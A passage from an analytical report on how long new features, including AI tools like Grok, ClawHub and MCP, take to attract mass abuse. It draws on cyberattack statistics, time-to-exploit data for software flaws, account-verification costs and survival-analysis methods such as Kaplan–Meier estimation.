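The NCSC's statement describes only attacks in which AI played a part, so it doesn't show whether the total number of attacks rose. If attackers used agents for break-ins they would otherwise have done by hand, AI-assisted attacks would rise sharply while the total stayed the same. The agency could test for this by publishing monthly counts of all incidents and of those with traces of an agentic framework. If both counts rose by similar amounts, AI would probably be adding attacks, but if only the second rose, attackers would mostly be changing tools.

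Serious attacks on Britain were already increasing before autumn 2026. The NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up 129% from 89 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. That increase came a year before the rise that the NCSC connected with AI agents. Anyone comparing autumn 2026 with the previous autumn would therefore attribute to AI some growth that might have happened without it.

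Japan's figures are the best evidence that the total rose, because they count breaches of every kind and a slow upward trend can't easily explain a sevenfold increase within half a year. But one attack on a company that stores data for many others can lead to dozens of reports, so a few such attacks could noticeably affect a count that covers only 16 days. The number of reports that involved AI is also unknown. It is reasonable to conclude that something changed in Japan that October and that AI probably contributed, but not to attribute all 830 reports to it.

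Financial losses are even harder to interpret, because they were already growing quickly before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center almost tripled from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2022, then doubled to nearly $21 billion in 2025. People often cite growth like the later doubling as a sign of AI's effect.

Whether losses in 2025 were unusually high depends on how the earlier trend is extended. They would have reached about $17 billion if they had kept growing by the same number of dollars each year as in 2019–2022, or about $30 billion if they had kept growing by the same percentage. The actual total was almost $4 billion above the first figure and more than $9 billion below the second, so the same data can suggest either that AI added billions to losses or that growth slowed after ChatGPT arrived. Luu and Samuel made a similar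 choice when they used straight trend lines.

The FBI's totals also include only what victims report, and they cover every kind of internet crime. Fraud accounted for more than four-fifths of the losses in 2024, so even a sharp rise in hacking would barely affect total losses. The figures for 2026, the first that could reflect that autumn's attacks, are not due until 2027.

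## Why does abuse take days in some cases and years in others, and is the delay shrinking?

Abuse tends to start within days when abusers already have everything they need at launch. It can take years when something is missing, such as a large audience or a way to make money. Security companies have timed attacks on flaws in ordinary software for years, and that delay has shrunk. Recent features also seem to attract mass abuse sooner than older ones did, but part of that difference arises because a feature released in 2022 can't yet have a lag of seven years.

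### What an abuser needs

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, divide the path from a new capability to lasting harm into awareness, deployment and sustained use, with voice cloning as their example. Awareness means that a would-be abuser knows about the capability and believes it will help. In a criminal group, it may also mean persuading a boss to pay for it. Deployment takes skill, working software and a way around any safeguards. It is easiest when the capability fits into something the abuser already does, which they call "slottability". For example, a gang that runs phone scams can add a cloned voice without changing the rest of its business. Abusers keep using the capability only if it benefits them and they can tell that it does.

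Ovadya and Whittlestone warn that a technology isn't necessarily safe just because nobody has abused it yet. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in live video, had existed for three years by 2019, but nobody had turned it into a product that ordinary people could use.

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a "Misuse Chain", in which someone with the necessary capabilities misuses a system, the misuse harms victims, and others respond. Some of those capabilities have nothing to do with AI. Someone with a design for a new toxin still needs the chemicals to make it, and someone spreading machine-written propaganda needs social media accounts that look genuine. The delay before abuse can therefore depend on things the developer neither supplies nor controls.

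Research on how ordinary innovations spread helps explain the gap between the first abuse and large-scale abuse. Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) argues that a few adventurous people try a new thing first and most others wait until they have seen it work. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. People adopt sooner when the new thing is clearly better than what they have, fits their habits, is simple, is easy to try and produces results that others can see. Grok's public photo edits met nearly all of these conditions.

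Attacks on software flaws also take time to spread. *Kenna Prioritization to Prediction v6*, an older report from the Cyentia Institute, found that attacks on a flaw took about two and a half months to reach half as many organisations as they did at their peak. But Rogers was describing many people making separate decisions, and mass abuse sometimes takes only one or two people. Two accounts uploaded 90% of the malicious add-ons that Antiy CERT found on ClawHub. When software does the repetitive work, the thousandth abusive item may follow the first almost immediately.

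### Which explanations fit the cases?

The table gives the most plausible reason for the delay, or lack of one, in eight earlier cases.

| Feature | Lag to large-scale abuse | What seems to have been missing at release |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter paid verification | 2 days | Nothing |
| ClawHub | About 1 month | Enough users worth robbing |
| Grok, public photo edits | 8 to 9 months | Public awareness |
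| GPT-2 | Over 9 months (?) | An advantage over ordinary spam |
| Android Market | 28 months | Users, and popular apps to copy |
| Zoom meetings | 7 years | Users |
| Apple App Store | 7 years | A way past Apple's review |
| Email | About 25 years | Customers, and freedom to advertise |

Explanations like these are easy to invent afterwards, because with half a dozen possible causes to choose from, anyone can find one that was missing in a slow case. A cause is more convincing if it also explains why other cases were fast.

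A shortage of users delays only some kinds of abuse. Thieves who prey on a feature's own users need plenty of them, and pranksters need meetings to disrupt. But people abused Stable Diffusion and ElevenLabs within days of launch, because the victims were outsiders and a single person with the tool could harm them.

Abuse also takes longer when it requires more skill, which software flaws show more clearly than AI products do. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* describes two flaws from 2023 that the security company Mandiant had studied. One was in WooCommerce Payments, an add-on that lets websites take payments. It was simple to exploit, so attackers could automate their attacks, which began soon after attack code became available. The other was in Fortinet's software for secure remote access. It also got immediate publicity and had attack code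 released for it, but exploitation took much longer because attackers had to get past several layers of memory protection.

Publicity alone is a poor predictor of abuse. Among 2023 flaws, 58% of those with media coverage and 72% of those with public attack code had no known exploitation. Mandiant also found no consistent relationship between the release of attack code and the timing of attacks. Cyentia Institute's figures suggest an exception when attack code comes out before the patch, while victims can't yet protect themselves. In those cases, attackers had the upper hand for 12 of about 15 months, compared with about nine on average.

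With Grok, by contrast, publicity seems to have been decisive. Editing photos was free, required no skill and put the results in front of a huge audience, so many potential abusers lacked only the idea. The Fortinet attackers knew about the flaw but still had hard work to do. Awareness therefore explains a delay only when there are few other obstacles.

Abusers also compare a new tool with what they already have. Spammers had little need for GPT-2, and novice hackers could already get attack scripts without a chatbot. Even voice cloning has a strong alternative in human callers. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual report (Kutscher, 2026), attributes 11% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 to voice phishing, in which criminals phone people and talk them into granting access. Email phishing had fallen to 6%. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22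 seconds, Mandiant finds*, one group impersonated employees and asked help desks to reset their passwords. Help desk staff at a large company probably don't know most employees' voices, so a clone may add little to that scam, though it would be far more useful for deceiving the impersonated person's relatives.

The effect of built-in distribution is hard to separate from that of a large user base, since large platforms offer both. Twitter showed impostors' posts to people who already trusted the tick, and Grok replied in public conversations. People who made fake nudes with Stable Diffusion had to find an audience elsewhere, but they found one on 4chan within two days. A public platform therefore seems to increase the amount of abuse more reliably than it makes the first abuse happen sooner.

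### When only one thing changes

Comparing the same feature before and after a change gives better evidence than comparing different products, because fewer other things differ. Zoom meetings had been easy to enter for years, and mass intrusions followed within weeks of a roughly twentyfold rise in participants. This strongly suggests that adoption affects the delay, although the pandemic also left many bored people at home.

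Grok provides similar evidence about publicity. Users could already request public edits for eight months before the surge, which began the day Elon Musk shared his bikini picture. The comparison isn't perfect, because the "Edit Image" button had arrived a week earlier, but neither the price nor the basic ability changed that day.

Anderljung and Hazell suggest that identity checks and a small subscription fee could make it harder for propagandists to get convincing accounts. Twitter accidentally tested whether a fee can replace a check when it began selling the blue tick for $7.99 without really verifying identity. Impostors appeared the same day. Each needed only one account, and the fee also bought them a mark of trust. A fee on every account might still deter someone who needs thousands of them.

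### Phone checks and the price of fake accounts

People who send spam or post fake reviews often buy accounts in bulk from criminals who specialise in registering them. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, uses the prices to measure defences, since a better defence should cost more to get past. The National Academies' *Emerging Technology Intersections and Partnerships for Counterproliferation* (2020) recounts that his team saw the price of bulk Google accounts rise tenfold when Google began sending new users a code by text message.

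That is among the best evidence that friction works, because the change has a clear date and the researchers could compare Google with other email providers. But it measures the cost of abuse rather than the amount. Presumably some buyers gave up and others paid more.

Phone verification then became less effective. For *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues tracked the prices of phone-verified Google accounts and bought several thousand. Merchants charged $85 to $500 per thousand, compared with $8 for unverified Yahoo accounts. Over eight months, the price at the cheaper merchants fell by 30 to 40%. Criminals had found an internet service that gave a free phone number to anyone who solved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. They could use each number to claim five forwarding numbers from Google's phone service,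 and each forwarding number to verify five accounts. Solving one puzzle therefore yielded 25 accounts, and human solvers charged about 70 cents per thousand puzzles.

Google blocked the free numbers in January and limited other internet numbers to one account each. Prices returned to their earlier level. When the researchers bought another batch in April, 12% of the accounts used the phone carrier behind the trick, down from 80%, but the merchants had already found some new internet phone services. The price rose when Google added friction, fell when criminals got around it, and rose again when Google closed the loophole, so the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence.

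At those prices, 10,000 verified accounts cost between $850 and $5,000, which would make a scheme that earns a few cents per account unprofitable. A single account cost at most 50 cents, so phone checks would hardly slow down a harasser who needs only one. Savage makes a similar point about CAPTCHAs, which filter out attackers who expect to earn less from an account than it costs to open, even though security experts often dismiss them because they are so cheap to solve. Friction therefore delays abuse that needs many accounts much more than abuse that needs one. ElevenLabs's payment requirement was unlikely to stop the Biden robocall, which took a single recording.

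Criminals can also spread the cost of friction across several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (2026) assumes that five accounts can share one SIM card. At 14 to 42 cents per card, each account then costs about 3 to 8 cents, and a company that assumed one card per account would overestimate the cost fivefold. The paper uses the 2014 prices to test a method, not to estimate today's costs.

Disposable phone numbers have made sharing easier still. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that sites offering such numbers received millions of messages a year linked to fake accounts, up from thousands when last measured in 2018. Google, Facebook and banks were sending codes to them. Some companies that ask for a phone number never check it. *INFERMAL* (2025) tested 31 companies that sell web addresses and found that 26 sent confirmation emails but only six checked that the phone number worked.

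The most effective obstacle to abuse may be far from the feature. When Savage's team traced how spammers made money, they found that replacing a blocked web address cost almost nothing. Replacements made up less than 2% of costs at several illegal pharmacies, which earned most of their revenue from blocked addresses after the block. But all the sellers needed a bank to accept card payments, and few banks would do it. Savage's team and Microsoft went after those bank accounts and stopped virtually all online sales of counterfeit Microsoft software for 18 months, without any change to email. A forecaster using Anderljung and Hazell's chain would look for this kind of dependence.

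Most delays that defences create are much shorter. Facebook found that attackers it blocked directly usually changed tactics within hours. It got better results by letting them continue and silently undoing their work later, at random times, so that they couldn't tell what had given them away. In Ovadya and Whittlestone's terms, Facebook damaged the attackers' ability to judge whether their efforts were working.

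### The best-measured lag

Time-to-exploit is the number of days from the release of a patch for a software flaw to the first known attack that uses the flaw. If a company releases a patch on 1 March and the first known attack comes on 11 March, the time-to-exploit is 10 days. If the first known attack came on 19 February, it is −10 days. Mandiant averages this number across flaws that attackers have exploited. A flaw first exploited before a patch exists is called a zero-day, and one first exploited afterwards is called an n-day.

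Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* gives Mandiant's averages up to 2022, and the two Help Net Security articles give the later ones. The zero-day counts come from Mandiant for 2019, 2021 and 2022, and from Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) of Google's threat intelligence group for 2023 onwards.

| Period | Average time-to-exploit | Zero-days as a share of exploited flaws | Zero-days counted |
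|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | – | 32 in 2019 |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | 61% | – |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 62% | 81, then 55 |
| 2023 | 5 days | 70% | 100 |
| 2024 | −1 day | – | 78 |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | – | 90 |

A negative average means that the head starts on zero-days outweigh the delays on n-days, not that attackers can now exploit every flaw before its patch. In 2023 Mandiant studied 97 zero-days and 41 n-days. If the n-days were exploited an average of 30 days after the patch, an overall average of 5 days would require the zero-day attacks to have begun an average of about six days before it. If they had begun about 23 days before it, the overall average would have been −7 days, with no change in how quickly anyone exploited patched flaws.

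The average therefore also depends on software makers and investigators. It falls if a company takes an extra three weeks to patch a flaw that criminals are already using, or if investigators get better at finding old traces of an attack. The dates are rough because, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, victims often don't disclose them or give only a month or quarter.

A few long-running attacks can also shift the average a lot. In 2012, Dumitraș and colleagues measured 18 zero-day attacks using data from 11 million computers. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with a mean of about ten months. In a set of 138 flaws, one ten-month head start lowers the average by about two days, so three would explain the whole drop from 5 days to −1. If all 97 zero-days of 2023 had lasted that long, the average would have been around −200 days. Mandiant's average was much closer to zero,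 so either defenders now discover such attacks much sooner than in 2012, or Mandiant's figures leave out extreme cases or most of the time before discovery.

### Are more zero-days driving the fall?

The share of zero-days barely changed while the average dropped from 44 to 32 days, so it can't explain that part of the decline. In 2023, the share rose from 62% to 70%. If zero-days counted as 0 and n-days had taken as long as before, that rise would have lowered the average from 32 to about 25 days, which is about a quarter of the drop to 5. Counting zero-days as negative would make the effect somewhat larger, but faster exploitation of n-days or longer head starts on zero-days would still have to explain much of the rest.

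After 2023 the average kept falling, although the number of zero-days did not keep rising. Google's count fell by 22% in 2024, then partly recovered. Charrier and colleagues see it stabilising at between 60 and 100 a year. Zero-days' share of exploited flaws may still have risen if attackers exploited fewer n-days, and attackers do favour zero-days for their biggest campaigns. Most of the flaws that criminals and spies exploited most often in 2023 were zero-days, compared with fewer than half the year before, according to an intelligence agencies' summary quoted by Schneier (2024) in *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*. Mandiant's three most exploited flaws of 2025 were all zero-days.

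The early averages may not be comparable with the later ones. In 2021–22, 62% of exploited flaws were zero-days. If each of these counted as 0 days or less, the other 38% must have averaged at least 84 days to produce an overall average of 32. Yet Duo reports that exploitation was likely within a month of the patch. A few very late cases could explain both figures. Otherwise, the older averages probably left out zero-days, and part of the sudden drop in 2023 comes from a change in method.

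Other companies' figures make the trend look less dramatic. *Network Defenders Have About a Week to Patch Flaw, Study Finds* (Lemos, 2014) described 188 flaws that attackers typically exploited 7.5 days after publication. Tenable's *Quantifying the Attacker's First-Mover Advantage* reported that, for flaws from late 2017, attack code became available after a median of 5.5 days. The security company Rapid7 put the median time to exploitation at one day in 2022, according to TechTarget, when Mandiant's average was still 32 days. These studies measure the time between different events. But a few very slow cases can raise an average without changing the median, so a week could have been typical long before Mandiant's average fell to five days.

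Rapid7's data still indicate that attackers became faster, though probably not by as much as a fall from 63 days to −7 suggests. In 2022, attackers exploited 56% of the flaws Rapid7 studied within a week of disclosure. Rapid7 called that a rise of 12% over 2021 and 87% over 2020, which implies shares of about 50% and 30% in those years.

AI probably explains little of the change up to 2025. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI, and most of the decline came before AI agents were in wide use. The 2025 average is an early estimate, and late attacks on flaws patched that year could still raise it. It also can't reflect the rise in AI-assisted attacks that British authorities saw from September 2026.

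### Is a software flaw a fair model for a new feature?

When a company patches a flaw, millions of people may already be running the vulnerable program, so attackers have victims from the start, and often tools and buyers too. But a new feature may have almost no users on its first day, as with MCP and Android Market. Features also can't usually have a negative lag, meaning abuse that begins before launch, because the public doesn't have access yet. Leaks are an exception, such as the one before Stable Diffusion's release.

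Time-to-exploit also leaves out the many flaws that attackers ignore, so it estimates only how soon an attack comes if there is one. A company launching a feature needs to know both the likely delay and the chance that serious abuse happens at all. If it relied on Mandiant's average alone, it would expect every new feature to be abused within days.

Attackers who exploit a flaw also have a reason to hurry, because the flaw becomes less useful as people install the patch. The intelligence agencies that Schneier quotes found that attackers were most successful within two years of a flaw's disclosure. A feature that works as designed has no patch, so an abuser can wait until more people use it.

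The comparison with software flaws is most useful when a company adds a feature to a product that already has many users. Twitter's paid tick reached an existing audience immediately, much as a flaw in popular software does. The comparison would also apply to an AI agent added to a widely used browser through an update, especially if attackers could steal from it with their existing methods. Criminals have become much faster at using access that others have already gained. In 2022, the median time between one group breaking into a network and another taking over was more than eight hours. By 2025 it was 22 seconds, according to Kutscher, because the first group often installed the second group's software during the break-in.

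### Are defences getting faster too?

A shorter lag does more harm if defences take as long as before. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how long it took for different technologies to get a standard list of risks or a government framework. Several of the lists came from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security.

| Technology | Start | End | Delay |
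|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a website's database | First documented, 1998 | OWASP's general list of risks, 2004 | 6 years |
| Mobile apps | iPhone, 2007 | OWASP's mobile list, 2014 | About 7 years |
| Internet-connected devices | Mirai, malware that hijacked them, 2016 | Government measures, 2020 | About 4 years |
| Model Context Protocol | Release, November 2024 | Singapore's framework for AI agents, January 2026 | 14 months |

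These delays don't form a proper trend, because two start with an attack and two with a product, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the end points differ too. The most comparable delays are those for OWASP's own lists. Its mobile list came about seven years after the iPhone, and its list for AI agents came in December 2025, 13 months after MCP. OWASP and governments do seem to publish guidance faster now, perhaps because they have earlier documents to adapt.

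Zhang and colleagues consider it meaningful that in each case release came first, then defence, then governance. Some of that order is nearly inevitable, because people rarely write rules for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

A published list also protects nobody until developers act on it, and a quick technical fix may address the wrong problem. MCP launched without authentication, a way of checking who is connecting. Its developers added it four months later, well before the first known malicious server, postmark-mcp, appeared in September 2025. But authentication would not have protected the victims, who installed the server themselves because they believed it was genuine. Singapore's framework came out four months after that attack, and Zhang and colleagues describe such early measures as largely non-binding.

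### Shorter for whom?

The lags for new features appear to have fallen sharply. In the earlier tables, all five features released before 2014 took at least 28 months to attract large-scale abuse. Every feature released since 2018 that has an established date took 13 months or less.

That comparison exaggerates the change. It leaves out AirTags, MCP and Claude Code, for which nobody has established when large-scale abuse began, if it has, and some of these may have long lags. The older cases are also famous partly because their lags were so long. Some early technologies were abused quickly, as when Victorians washed Penny Black stamps to reuse them. Records are better now, so researchers are more likely to notice abuse in its first months.

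Part of the apparent drop in the delay is probably real, because new products can now reach a large audience much faster. Email, Zoom and ClawHub all attracted mass abuse soon after their potential audiences grew. Three cases can't establish a trend, but they suggest that much of the old delay was the time products took to gain users. Features added to products that already have hundreds of millions of users don't have that delay.

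The evidence that delays are shrinking is strongest for attacks on known software flaws, and reasonable for abuse that takes little skill and can start with an existing audience or criminal method. It doesn't extend to fraud with cloned voices, which has no reliable start date, or to espionage, which may stay hidden for years. The seven-year delays of Zoom and the App Store are poor guides to how soon an update to a popular product will be abused. A standalone tool with few users could still go a long time with little abuse, and that period could end as abruptly as Zoom's did.

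## How can a delay be estimated from a few uneven cases?

A forecaster can estimate how soon a feature will be abused by collecting similar past features and working out what share had been abused after one month, three months and so on. The arithmetic can be done by hand, but it is much harder to choose the right features and decide how to treat those with no known abuse. The recorded cases suggest that the chance of large-scale abuse within three months is about a third for harassment, a fifth for attacks through marketplaces and close to zero for other abuse for profit, but there are so few cases that the true chance could be the same for all three.

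### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to the new one to supply a starting estimate. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes how to forecast from one in three steps: choose the class, find out how its outcomes were distributed, and place the new case in that distribution.

He illustrates it with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Then somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

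Flyvbjerg wants a class broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for its cases to be comparable, and he concedes that this is harder for unfamiliar technologies. Grok's "Edit Image" button, for example, fits three different classes. As an image tool, it belongs with Stable Diffusion, which took up to 13 months to attract large-scale abuse. As an addition to a huge social network, it belongs with Twitter's paid tick, which took two days. Like FakeApp, it was also a more convenient version of something people were already misusing, and in that class the first abuse came before the release.

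All three classes are reasonable, and a forecaster can't choose between them by calculation. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this difficulty affects every major interpretation of probability, including the view that a probability is a personal degree of belief, so a forecaster can't avoid it by calling the estimate a judgement. It helps to choose the class by what abusers would need, before looking at the lags, and to report the results for more than one class.

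### Survival and hazard

Medical researchers have long had to estimate delays when some patients have not yet relapsed or died. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the two quantities used for this. The survival function, S(t), is the probability of reaching time t without the event. For a new feature, it is the chance of going t months after launch without large-scale abuse, so the chance of such abuse by then is 1 − S(t). The hazard is the chance per unit of time that abuse begins, given that it has not begun yet.

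If the hazard stays at h per month, the two are linked by a simple formula:

S(t) = e^(−h × t)

With a hazard of 0.1 a month, the chance that a feature goes three months without mass abuse, S(3), is about 0.74, so the chance of mass abuse within three months is about 26%. Multiplying 0.1 by three gives 30%, which is too high because a feature that attracts mass abuse in the first month can't do so for the first time in the second.

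The estimate of a constant hazard is the number of events divided by the total time under observation. Twelve features watched for five months each provide 60 feature-months, and so does one feature watched for five years. In *Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate and Estimating the Confidence Interval*, Akaishi, Ishii and colleagues (2022) use the same method for relapses of neurological diseases. They warn that it works only if the rate is roughly the same for all patients and throughout the period.

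Features often don't meet that condition. Clark and colleagues show hazards that rise, fall, or rise and then fall. Zoom's hazard was very low for seven years, then rose sharply in March 2020. A heavily publicised feature may be most vulnerable in its first weeks.

Security researchers have applied survival analysis to similar delays. *Forecasting the risk of software choices* (2024) estimates the time from the release of a piece of shared code to the disclosure of a flaw in it. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) measures the time from a flaw's publication to its first use by an advanced hacking group. Attackers exploited roughly 40% of the flaws before publication and another 27% within a month after it. Like the time-to-exploit averages, these figures cover only exploited flaws.

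### Features that nobody has abused yet

A censored case is a feature for which no large-scale abuse had been recorded when observation ended. Its lag is unknown, but it must be longer than the time observed. The Kaplan–Meier method uses that partial information:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all event times up to t

Here d is the number of features that attract large-scale abuse at a given time, and n is the number still under observation just before then. The five marketplaces and add-on systems from the earlier tables show how the estimate works.

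| Time since release | What happened | n | d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Mass attack on ClawHub | 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 months | Record for coding-agent skills ends | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 10 months | Record for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) ends | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 28 months | DroidDream on Android Market | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 86 months | XcodeGhost in Apple's App Store | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

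Skills and MCP count towards n for as long as there is evidence about them, then drop out without lowering S(t). Leaving them out would make ClawHub one case in three instead of one in five, raising the estimated chance of mass abuse within a month from 20% to 33%. Assuming they will never attract mass abuse would instead understate the risk.

"Not established" in the earlier tables doesn't mean that nothing happened. The observation period for skills therefore ends in January 2026, when researchers counted 157 malicious skills. Extending it to December 2026 would assume eleven more months without mass abuse, which nobody has checked.

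Epidemiologists had the same problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when they wanted to know how long people took to develop symptoms but had data only on people who already had them. Someone infected two days before the data ended could be included only if they had developed symptoms unusually quickly. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* reports that, in Wuhan data ending on 20 January 2020, correcting for this raised the average incubation period from 3.49 to 4.69 days. The estimated risk of an incubation period longer than 14 days changed much more, from 0.06% to 0.75%, because leaving out unfinished cases mainly hides long delays.

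*Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* adds that the distortion is worst while an outbreak grows exponentially, because more of the cases are recent. The number of AI features is also growing quickly, so a list of known abuses will include many recent features, whose lags can't yet be long.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a company watches twelve new features for a total of 60 feature-months, and eight of the features attract large-scale abuse. The hazard is 8/60, or 0.133 a month, and the chance of such abuse within three months is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

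With only eight events, luck could affect the estimate. *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, a table for counts of random independent events, gives 95% limits of 3.45 and 15.76 for a count of eight. Dividing both limits by 60 and applying the formula gives a three-month chance between 16% and 55%.

Now suppose the features were of two kinds. Six were easy to abuse and the other six were not.

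| Group | Events | Feature-months | Hazard per month | Chance within three months | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 8 | 60 | 0.133 | 33% | 16–55% |
| Six easy to abuse | 5 | 6 | 0.833 | 92% | 56% to over 99% |
| Six others | 3 | 54 | 0.056 | 15% | 3–39% |

The pooled figure of 33% describes neither group and is well below the average of the two, 54%. Features that are easy to abuse drop out of observation almost at once, so the other six supply 54 of the 60 feature-months and largely determine the pooled hazard. A company that used 33% for its next feature would guard an easy target far too little and overspend on a hard one.

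Mixing the groups also makes features seem to get safer with age. At these hazards, about 90% of the features still free of mass abuse after three months would belong to the harder group. The pooled hazard would therefore fall over time, even though no individual feature had become safer.

In the same example, excluding the censored cases, which are the four features without mass abuse, would inflate the estimate. If those features supplied 36 of the 60 feature-months, leaving them out would raise the monthly hazard from 8/60 to 8/24 and the three-month chance of mass abuse from 33% to 63%.

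The split is useful only if people can tell the two kinds of feature apart before seeing the results. Anyone who sorts them afterward will tend to label the quickly abused ones as easy, so the difference between the groups won't be evidence for the split.

Delays vary just as widely for software flaws. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, cite earlier research in which attack code was published after a median of 2 days but a mean of 91. They therefore report medians, and separate flaws exploited before a patch from those exploited afterwards.

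### What the formula can't correct

The biggest problem with the recorded cases is selection on the outcome. Most of the features were recorded because people abused them, and nobody keeps a list of features that launched and caused no trouble. Two of the six harassment cases used below reached large-scale abuse within three months, which gives an estimated chance of 33%. If six similar features were missing from the list because they caused no trouble, the true share would be two in twelve, or 17%. With 54 missing features, it would be 3%. Kaplan–Meier can't correct this bias, because it only accounts for censored cases that are in the dataset.

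To avoid this, a researcher would have to start from releases instead of abuses, for example by listing every feature that ten companies launched in one year and following all of them for the next three. Until someone does that, estimates from famous cases mostly show how soon features that became notorious were abused.

A second problem is that most recorded dates give only the latest time abuse could have begun. Statisticians call such cases left-censored. Stable Diffusion is one, and treating its delay as exactly 13 months makes abuse look slower than it probably was.

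Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found the same weakness in records of exploited software flaws, which are far better than records of AI abuse. For 2,401 of 3,756 flaws, the earliest evidence of exploitation was the day a catalogue listed the flaw. And 1,041 of the dates fell on days when a catalogue had listed or imported a large batch, so they reflected catalogue updates and gave little information about the attacks. One data collector also recorded the publication of attack code as an attack. That mistake produced 40% of the exploitation dates in the researchers' first measurement, and they could correct it because they had kept the source of every date. A list of AI abuses should also include the source of every date, along with the earliest and latest possible dates for each case.

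The third problem is that companies withdraw some features early. Clark and colleagues explain that the standard method is valid only if cases that leave observation are as likely to have the event later as those that remain. This assumption fails in a clinical trial if patients leave because they are getting worse. It also fails if a company withdraws a feature because it expects abuse, and treating that feature as an ordinary censored case makes the rest look too safe. A feature withdrawn because hardly anyone used it has the opposite effect.

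The definition used here counts a withdrawal forced by abuse as large-scale abuse, which removes only part of the problem. In the table above, observation of MCP ends at ten months because that is when the malicious server postmark-mcp came to light, so the cutoff is not independent of abuse.

### Estimates from the recorded cases

The estimates below are hand calculations from the dates in the earlier tables, and no cited source has made or checked them. They cover only large-scale abuse. A plus sign marks a censored case.

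| Type of abuse | Lags used |
|---|---|
| Harassment | Twitter's paid tick, 2 days; ElevenLabs, 9 days; Grok's public edits, 8.5 months; AirTag, 12+ months; Stable Diffusion, 13 months; Zoom, 87 months |
| Profit-seeking, outside marketplaces | ChatGPT, 8 months; GPT-2, 9+ months; Claude Code used against others, 15+ months; Usenet, 14 years; email, 25 years |
| Marketplace attacks | ClawHub, 1 month; skills, 3+ months; MCP, 10+ months; Android Market, 28 months; App Store, 86 months |

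The classification is rough because harassment includes pranks and impersonation, and marketplace attackers usually want money too. FakeApp and DeepNude are left out because they were built for abuse. Fraud with cloned voices is left out because voice cloning has no single release date. Each product appears once, so the same wave of Grok images doesn't count three times.

| Type of abuse | Chance within 3 months | Chance within 12 months | Median lag |
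|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 33% (4–78%) | 50% (12–88%) | 8 to 9 months |
| Profit-seeking | 0% (0–52%) | 20% (0–79%) | 14 years |
| Marketplace attacks | 20% (1–72%) | 20% (0–88%) | 28 months |

The figures in brackets are 95% intervals. Statistical software often calculates these with Greenwood's formula, but that understates the uncertainty in small samples, according to *Methods for Improving the Variance Estimator of the Kaplan–Meier Survival Function*. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* describes using an effective sample size instead, calculated by dividing the number of cases still under observation by S(t). At 12 months, two marketplaces remain and S(t) is 0.8, so the effective sample size is 2.5. I calculated the intervals in the table by using the effective sample size in the exact binomial method, the standard calculation for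 a proportion in a small sample.

All the intervals overlap heavily, so these numbers couldn't establish the order of the three groups by themselves, although that order fits the earlier explanations. The intervals also allow only for chance. They don't account for missing quiet features or wrong dates, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Small changes to the definitions or dates move the estimates a long way.

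| Change | Estimate affected | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore operators' restrictions and require 1,000 recorded cases | Harassment, 3 months | 33% | 0% |
| Raise the threshold from 1,000 to 10,000 | Marketplaces, 12 months | 20% | 0% |
| Lower the threshold from 1,000 to 100 | Marketplaces, 3 months | 20% | 40% |
| Accept Koi Security's estimate of emails stolen through MCP | Marketplaces, 12 months | 20% | 47% |
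| Date Stable Diffusion's mass abuse to month 2 instead of 13 | Harassment, 3 months | 33% | 50% |
| Date ChatGPT's mass abuse to month 2 instead of 8 | Profit-seeking, 3 months | 0% | 20% |
| Include FakeApp and DeepNude | Harassment, 12 months | 50% | 63% |

The first change has a large effect because Twitter's tick and ElevenLabs qualify within days only through the company's response. Without the clause that counts such responses, Twitter's record ends after two days, before the case qualifies, and ElevenLabs's lag becomes about a year. The threshold matters because ClawHub, with 1,184 malicious add-ons, is the only marketplace known to have reached 1,000 in its first year.

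The median for profit-seeking abuse is especially fragile. If the clock for email starts when the internet opened to business in the mid-1990s, and mass spam followed 18 months later, the median falls from 14 years to 18 months. If spam followed after 12 months instead, the median returns to 14 years, because Claude Code would still have been under observation at 12 months and the survival estimate would stop just above one half. The median is therefore too unstable to use for planning. The shares at 3 and 12 months are somewhat more useful, provided they are reported with their intervals.

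### What incident databases could add

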